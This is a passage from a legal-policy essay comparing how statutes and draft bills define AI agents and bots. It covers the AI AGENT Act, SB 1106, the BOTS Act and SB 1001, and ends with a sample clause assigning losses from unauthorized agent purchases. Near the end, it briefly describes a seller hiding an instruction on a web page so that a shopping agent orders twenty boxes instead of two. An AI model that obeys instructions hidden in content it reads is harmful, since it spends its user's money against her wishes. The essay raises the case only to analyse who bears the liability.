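Excluding AI from the definition of "person" in this way would probably change little for people who use agents. If a woman has her agent write and send a request for public records, the request is hers, just as it would be if she had used a typewriter. The exclusion matters when nobody is behind the request. Harder cases fall in between, such as a campaign group whose agent writes ten thousand different comments on a planning proposal for supporters who each clicked "yes" once. Each comment has a person behind it, but hardly any of those people have read the comment submitted in their name.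 The exclusion doesn't settle how much a supporter must do before a comment counts as hers.

Oakland Privacy's worry about AB 410 was that careless wording might imply some kind of personhood for AI systems. An express exclusion is a simple way to prevent that, and it doesn't require explaining how the software works.

### Europe and Singapore

The European Union's AI Act covers machine-based systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which sets almost no minimum. Under guidelines the European Commission published in February 2025, a system has some autonomy if it can produce an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly, even if a person has to type in every input. Only software that works entirely under manual control fails this test. The definition also requires that a system "infers" how to generate its outputs, which excludes far more software, such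 as a ticket script whose author wrote every rule. The Act covers both chatbots and AI agents.

European regulators therefore don't have to decide when a chatbot becomes an agent. The drawback is that the Act's main duties don't depend on the difference either. Many of them depend on the purpose a company intends for its system, and one general-purpose agent might both sort job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, and order office supplies.

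Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It describes features that agents usually share, such as planning over several steps and acting on the plan, but does not define exactly what counts as one. Its advice depends on what an agent can access, whether its actions can be undone, and when a person should approve them. A company that isn't sure whether its product is an agent can follow the advice anyway, with little downside if it isn't one.

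### Do agents need a definition of their own?

American law has defined an "electronic agent" since 1999, and nearly every system that SB 1106 describes would meet that definition whenever it acts without someone reviewing the action. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote that SB 1106 would be the first federal or state law to define agentic AI, which may be true of the phrase itself.

The case for relying on existing law starts with rules that already apply to agents. UETA makes an agent's purchases binding, the BOTS Act forbids getting around ticket controls by any means, and California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI's autonomy. Judge Smith decided the Perplexity case by asking who gained access to a computer, without defining an agent. The AI AGENT Act would also leave much to older law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user,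 or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. If someone tells her agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a suite she can't afford, a judge would still turn to contract and agency law.

Legislatures can also write new rules for what agents do without naming agents. On September 30 Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), it prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If they rely on it primarily, a person has to corroborate the result. The law would cover an AI agent that fired people, but also a simple scoring program. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", and it has a point about the standards. If a manager approves fifty dismissals in ten minutes,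 it is hard to know whether she has corroborated anything. The drafters left agents undefined, but they still had to decide how much a person must do.

Senator Mark Warner's office replies that without clear rules, dominant platforms could shut out competing agents or steer people toward their own. The office's *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (2026) adds that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave like a fiduciary. Cabaldon replies that the state needs a shared vocabulary before it can regulate different systems differently.

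Warner has the stronger argument, at least on access. The Ninth Circuit's ruling did not require Amazon to let Perplexity's assistant in, and Amazon can still try to block it. A legislature that wants to change this has to create a new right and decide who holds it.

Congress could instead give the right to the customer, rather than to the agent or its provider, by forbidding large platforms to treat her worse for using software to do what she is allowed to do by hand. This conduct-based rule would protect scripts, screen readers and AI agents without defining any of them. But it would omit the registration, records and loyalty that Warner wants in exchange for access. To require those, the law has to identify the software whose providers owe them. Cabaldon's case for a definition is weaker, because his only uses for one in 2026 were a risk analysis and an inventory, and a rough description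 like Singapore's would have been enough for both.

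## Drafting approaches compared on eight programs

Nobody has had to comply with SB 1106 or the AI AGENT Act, so no court ruling can show where their definitions go wrong. The table applies their definitions, and those of three texts already in force, to a search crawler, a price scraper and six other programs.

The first column uses the definition of an electronic agent in *15 U.S.C. § 7006* (U.S. Congress, 2018), which requires that no individual review the action or take part in it at the time. The second uses the BOTS Act's ban on getting around ticket controls. The others use the definition of a bot in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* (part of SB 1001), the July text of SB 1106, and the "custodial user agent" in Senator Warner's draft of the AI AGENT Act.

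Some results depend on facts that the short program descriptions leave out. The table assumes that every website is large enough for the AI AGENT Act to apply, that the ticket script uses its buyer's own account, and that a customer gave the browser assistant and the unattended agent their tasks. It also assumes that the browser assistant places orders without stopping for approval.

| Program | Electronic agent | BOTS Act ban | SB 1001 "bot" | SB 1106 (July) | Custodial user agent |
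|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search crawler | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| Price scraper | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| Ticket-buying script | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Covered |
| Screen reader with autofill | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| Scheduled reorder | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
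| Scripted chat account | Covered | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered | Unclear |
| Browser assistant | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Covered | Unclear |
| Unattended agent on its provider's servers | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Covered | Covered |

### The unclear and surprising results

The definition of an electronic agent covers every program except the screen reader, whose user places each order herself. It even covers the chat account that sends replies an employee wrote, because nobody reviews each reply as it goes out. If the browser assistant stopped to ask its user to approve an order, it would no longer be an electronic agent for that order, but this hardly matters because the user would have to pay either way.

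The BOTS Act doesn't clearly cover any of the eight programs, because it bans conduct, and a program's description doesn't show whether anyone will use it to do what the Act bans. The ticket script is lawful as long as it doesn't get around a control. The ban doesn't require a purchase, so if the price scraper collected ticket prices by getting past a queue that enforced a purchase limit, its operator would arguably break the law.

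SB 1001 does not clearly cover any of them either, in this case because its wording is vague. Soon after the law passed, ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, warned that "substantially all" and "the result of a person" had no settled meaning, and gave a semi-automated customer-service account as an example. In the scripted chat account, an employee wrote every word, but the software decides which reply to send. The ticket script picks seats by rules that a person set. The detergent order is an easier case, because the customer chose the product and the schedule herself.

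The unattended agent comes closest to what most people would call a bot. But SB 1001 counts companies as persons, so the provider could argue that everything its agent does is "the result of a person."

That broad meaning of "person" may also allow companies to count as victims. SB 1001 forbids using a bot to deceive "another person in California", and a ticket company counts as a person. A broker whose script ordered seats under invented names might be deceiving the seller to bring about a sale. But the legislature was worried about voters and shoppers, so a judge might well hesitate to apply the law this way.

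Surprisingly, the definition in SB 1106 could cover some search crawlers. A crawler that follows links by fixed rules isn't artificial intelligence, so the definition doesn't cover it. But if the operator adds a model that learns which pages change often and sends the crawler there first, the crawler pursues a goal over many steps and adjusts its behavior to the results. It may also run the code on the pages it opens, and "executing code" is one of the bill's examples of acting in the world. Listing such a crawler in an inventory would do a state agency little harm, but a law that used the same definition to restrict agents might restrict search engines.

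Warner's draft gives unclear results for five of the eight programs, more than any other approach. The text the U.S. Senate published defines thirteen terms, but not "user" or "software-based agent". A company that scrapes a large shop's prices could claim to be a user of the shop that has authorized its own software to visit. The right to appoint an agent belongs to an "end user", which suggests an ordinary customer, but a price-comparison company would have a strong incentive to dispute that reading. A search engine could make the same argument for its crawler.

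The chat account's status depends on where it runs. On the company's own website, it doesn't act for a user of another company's platform. On a large social network it arguably does, because the company has an account there and the software answers messages for the company. The network might then have to let the company's chat software in through its interface for agents.

A screen reader follows its user's commands so closely that a judge probably wouldn't call it an agent, but the draft doesn't rule this out. A custodial user agent must keep real-time records of what it does for the user, and under the draft, the FTC must count every affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine. If a judge put a free screen reader in this category, and it had 100,000 users and kept no such records, its developer could in theory be fined for 100,000 violations.

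The browser assistant's result depends on the word "transparent", because the draft doesn't specify to whom the arrangement has to be transparent. The user knows about the assistant, but the platform doesn't, since the requests come from the user's own browser and the site may see nothing that distinguishes the assistant from the user.

The unattended agent is a custodial user agent, but the draft may limit how it shares work with other agents. An agent may not pass on a user's authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" without the user's specific permission. If "operated by another entity" describes only the AI system, the agent needs that permission before it hands a subtask to any other agent, including one run by its own provider. If the phrase also describes "agent", the provider's own agents can divide up the work without it.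 The Supreme Court settled a very similar question of grammar in *Duguid*. The second reading makes more sense here, since the user has already trusted the provider, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding "another entity's" before "agent".

### Forbidden acts and intentions

The BOTS Act names a forbidden act, and Judge Russell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland applied it to human buyers. One defendant in that case, Taylor Kurth, had agreed to a consent decree with Washington State in 2018 over his use of software to get around Ticketmaster's controls. According to the court's opinion, the FTC alleges that he and his co-defendants continued to evade Ticketmaster's purchase rules. The defendants say they do not use bots, which, if true, would be a complete defense under a law limited to software.

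A law that names a prohibited act still needs to define it. The House bill before the U.S. Congress in 2016 defined circumvention as avoiding, bypassing or disabling a technological measure "without the authority of" the ticketing system's operator, but the enacted law leaves the word undefined. The difference matters in the Key Investment Group case, where the defendants say that Ticketmaster encouraged what they did. Ticketmaster's permission would be a defense under the House wording. Judge Russell, applying the enacted law, left the effect of any encouragement for a later stage of the case.

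The facts alleged about one Bruce Springsteen concert show how awkward this could become. The defendants allegedly used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets, about 5.5 per account, although the limit was four. Some accounts must therefore have exceeded the limit, even if it applied to each account separately. The FTC can argue that this proves the violation, while the defendants can question whether a control that let those orders through enforced the limit.

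SB 1001 limits liability by intent, and after almost six years a legislative committee could not cite any enforcement. The law's disclosure rule is a better idea. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable, so an honest company can comply without having to prove what it intended. Disclosure works for deception because it removes much of the harm. It wouldn't work for ticket buying, because a fan who loses her seat to a script is no better off for knowing it.

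A drafter can also write a purpose test for software. The House ticket bill would have banned selling a program that was primarily designed to get around purchase limits, had little other commercial use, or was marketed as a way around the limits. The same kind of test in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act worked against RMG, but it would rarely reach the provider of a general-purpose assistant, even one whose customers often used it to evade limits. That result is reasonable only when the provider doesn't know what its customers are doing.

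### Thresholds and exemptions

Parties can still argue about what counts toward a numerical threshold. The CFAA requires $5,000 in losses for most civil suits, and Ryanair lost its jury verdict because a judge found it had not proved that much. Warner's threshold of 50 million "customers or subscribers" could lead to a similar dispute over whether to count people who use a service without an account.

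SB 1001 also has a numerical threshold, but it has almost no effect. The law defines an "online platform" as a site with at least 10 million monthly visitors or users in the United States, but its ban on deceptive bots applies anywhere "online", whatever the size of the site. The defined term matters in a separate provision, under which the law imposes no duty on the companies that run such platforms. The threshold may be left over from an early version of the bill that would have made platforms act on reports about bots.

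California's counting method is still worth copying. A site must reach the threshold in a majority of the previous twelve months, whereas Warner's draft requires only one month. A shop that exceeds the threshold only in December would meet Warner's test but not California's. Because retail sales are seasonal, retailers' status would change less from year to year under California's method.

A list of exemptions is easy to apply to the things it names. California's definition of an "automated decision system", which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators and databases, among others. Without the list, the definition might cover a spam filter, which uses statistics to decide which messages a person sees. But a lawyer can argue that the legislature meant to cover whatever it left off the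 list. Such lists also become outdated. The CFAA excludes automated typewriters and hand-held calculators from its definition of "computer", but that didn't stop the law from reaching practically every web server.

The BOTS Act's two exceptions, for investigating violations and for security research, have a more serious gap. A blind fan might use a tool to solve a visual CAPTCHA. If the CAPTCHA enforces a ticket limit, her tool circumvents it and neither exception covers her, though one more sentence in the Act would have protected her. She could argue that the seller should have offered a test she could pass, but that would be a separate claim under disability law.

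The July rewrite of SB 1106 kept the exclusion for a system that "only responds to direct prompts", but the exclusion still adds nothing. Such a system doesn't adjust its own behavior without waiting for the user, so it already falls outside the definition.

### "Capable of" and "used to"

The FCC adopted the widest version of a capability rule when it read "capacity" to include what a phone could do with a new app. A federal appeals court set that reading aside because it covered every smartphone. The electronic-agent definition instead depends on how someone uses a program, and it has caused little trouble since Congress enacted it in 2000.

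The two drafting devices give different results for a browser assistant that asks before every order. It isn't an electronic agent for those orders, but it may still be agentic AI under SB 1106 if the user can switch the confirmations off. So SB 1106 might treat an assistant sold with both settings as one product, while federal contract law might classify its orders differently depending on the setting.

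Defining systems by capability lets a regulator examine them before anyone gets hurt. California, for example, could ask its agencies to list every system able to log in to staff accounts, whether or not it had done so. A rule based on use can apply only after the use, and someone has to prove it happened. This argues for defining systems by capability in inventories and safety tests and by use in liability rules, provided the drafter says whether "capable" refers to the product as it now works or as someone could modify it.

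### Certification and updating

Warner's draft would let the FTC recognize private bodies to certify agents. The FTC would presume that an agent with a certificate in good standing met the duties of loyalty and care unless somebody showed otherwise. The ticket, autodialer and bot-account laws attached no such presumption to their definitions, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. The closest provision is SB 1001's disclosure rule, but disclosing the bot prevents liability under that law, whereas a presumption only shifts the burden of proof.

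An honest provider would benefit from knowing in advance roughly what it had to do. The scheme would depend heavily on the certifier, however. The draft disqualifies a body that gets most of its revenue from any single agent provider or platform, but a body that got 90 percent of its income from three large providers in equal shares would qualify. Certifiers would have to reassess agents only periodically, while a provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The presumption would protect the new version until the next assessment, unless the provider lost its good standing.

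There are also few standards to certify against yet. Goodman observes that the technical prerequisites for Warner's scheme, including ways for agents to deal with platforms privately and securely, do not exist. The draft gives the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to identify open protocols or write model standards for tasks such as verifying an agent's identity and withdrawing its permission.

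Legislators can also let an agency keep a definition up to date. The autodialer law used a weak form of this, in which the FCC interpreted words that Congress had written. The FCC's stretched reading of "capacity" failed in court, and since 2025 trial judges no longer have to follow even its more sensible readings. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes, but accepted that Congress can expressly authorize an agency to define a term. Adams and colleagues therefore overstate the decision when they conclude that policymakers can no longer leave definitions to agencies.

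The power to change a number is the safest kind to delegate, because everyone can see what Congress delegated. PolicyRisk's *HR8094* (2026), a tracker's summary of a House bill, describes such a power. The bill would regulate some providers of foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt to many uses. It could cover a provider that has more than 10 million monthly users or that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and the FTC could change those figures by rule. Warner's draft lets the FTC write detailed rules about access and registration, but it doesn't let the agency change the 50 million threshold.

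### Should the law name the technology?

Technology-neutral drafting means writing a rule that doesn't depend on a particular technique. The usual argument for it, which the California committee made about SB 1106, is that a definition tied to today's methods can fail to cover later systems that do the same harm.

Adams and colleagues offer some evidence that broader definitions need less revision. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, legislators and international bodies revised definitions that listed what AI systems can do, to make sure they covered systems that generate text and images. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which refers more generally to automated decision systems, needed no revision. But Congress has not passed the bill, so no company has had to work out whether it applies, no court has had to interpret it, and nobody knows how its definition would handle other problems.

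Neutral wording also tends to cover ordinary tools, which is why California's definition of an automated decision system has to exempt calculators. This breadth can be harmless. For example, the federal definition of an electronic agent covers both fixed scripts and AI agents, and either can make a valid contract.

In 2010 Paul Ohm, an American law professor, argued against technology neutrality in surveillance law. He favored specific terms because they effectively lapse when technology changes, and the legislature then has to decide again whether the rule still makes sense. Neutral terms extend old rules to new technology without a vote. His argument fits the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fairly well. Congress widened the act in 1986 and 1996, and thirty years later a judge had to ask whether its words made Perplexity's shopping assistant illegal, a question no legislator had considered.

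The ticket and telephone laws give mixed support to Ohm's expectation that legislators will come back. New York wrote a ticket law about automated software and later rewrote it to include people. Congress did not rewrite its definition of an autodialer, which stopped covering most mass-dialing systems in 2021. Five years later, courts were still dismissing claims under it. The delay has hurt people who get unwanted texts from a stored list.

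The companies a rule restricts can also often control when its terms become obsolete. Telemarketers stopped using number generators, and an agent's developer could remove the randomness that the June version of SB 1106 required for software to be covered. A legislature can get much of what Ohm wants by using neutral terms with an expiry date. California already does this for its report on automated decision systems, since the duty to submit it ends on January 1, 2029. An expiry date makes the legislature reconsider the rule whether or not anyone has changed the software. But if the legislature is too busy to act, useful rules expire along with obsolete ones.

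### A sample clause for software that buys

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that Warner's bill does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent buys something its user never authorized. A clause allocating those losses can be short and doesn't need to define an AI agent.

Illustration, not taken from any bill:

1. This section applies when a consumer authorizes software to place an order, a business supplies or operates that software, and the software chooses the seller, the item, the quantity or the price without her approving that choice before the order.
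2. If the software's choice is contrary to the consumer's instructions, the business must reimburse the loss that the order causes her, as long as she tells the business within 14 days of learning about the order.
3. The business must keep a record of her instructions. If it has no record, a court will presume that her account of them is correct.
4. This section does not change the contract between the consumer and the seller, and no agreement can waive it.
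5. This section expires five years after it takes effect.

"Consumer" would mean, as in the federal law on electronic contracts, an individual who obtains products or services "used primarily for personal, family, or household purposes".

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for two boxes of printer paper at $30 each and it orders twenty. If the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake, it can hold her to the order. If it lets her return the extra eighteen boxes for a 15 percent fee, she loses $81, which the assistant's provider must reimburse.

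The clause applies to the browser assistant and the unattended agent when either one shops for a consumer. It doesn't apply to the search crawler or the price scraper, which place no orders, or to the chat account, which answers customers on a company's behalf. It doesn't apply to the screen reader either, because its user chooses the goods and places the order herself.

Whether the clause protects someone using a ticket script depends on who supplied the script and what the tickets are for. A fan who wrote her own script has no claim because no business supplied it. If she pays for a ticket-buying service, the clause applies because the software picks the seats, but the service owes her nothing unless the seats contradict what she asked for. A broker gets no protection because he isn't buying for household use.

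The detergent reorder is unclear. The customer chose the shop, the product and the quantity, but if the price rises from $12 to $19 while the orders continue, it is hard to decide whether the software chose the new price or merely accepted it. The drafter could require fresh approval when a price rises by more than, say, 20 percent, but that would add another number for people to dispute.

A worse problem is that the café owner whose agent ordered a hundred boxes of cups instead of ten would get nothing, because she was buying for a business. Extending the clause to small businesses would help her, but it would need another threshold, since a company that employs a purchasing manager needs the protection less.

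The clause also leaves a gap when instructions are vague. The traveler who asked for "a good hotel in New York" would have no claim over an expensive suite, because it doesn't contradict her words. Warner's draft would forbid an agent to act against a user's "reasonable expectations". If the clause borrowed that phrase, it would cover the suite, but a court would have to decide what a reasonable traveler expects to pay in New York, and providers would have to guess the court's answer in advance.

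A seller can also influence an agent without making it disobey. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to adapt their pages to how agents read them, and sees no clear line between persuasion and interference. If a hidden instruction makes an agent order twenty boxes instead of two, the provider has to pay under the clause and try to recover the money from whoever hid the instruction. If a seller's page merely leads the agent to choose the more expensive of two suitable brands, the user has no claim, although she may lose more this way over a year than from one mistaken order.

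A provider can avoid the clause by adding an approval button. This is useful if it makes people check each order. But after many correct orders, many people will press the button without looking, and the provider will still have their approval on record. The clause could require the screen to show the seller, item, quantity and price, but it can't ensure that people read them.

The unattended agent raises the problem of attribution again. Its provider might pass the purchase to another company's agent, which might rely on a model from a third company. The clause applies to any business that "supplies or operates" the software, so all three might be liable, and it doesn't say how they should divide the loss. If each were liable to the consumer for the whole loss, she wouldn't have to work out which one made the mistake. But a company that publishes a free model might then be liable for a shopping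 agent that somebody else built with it, unless the drafter defined "supplies" more carefully than the illustration does.
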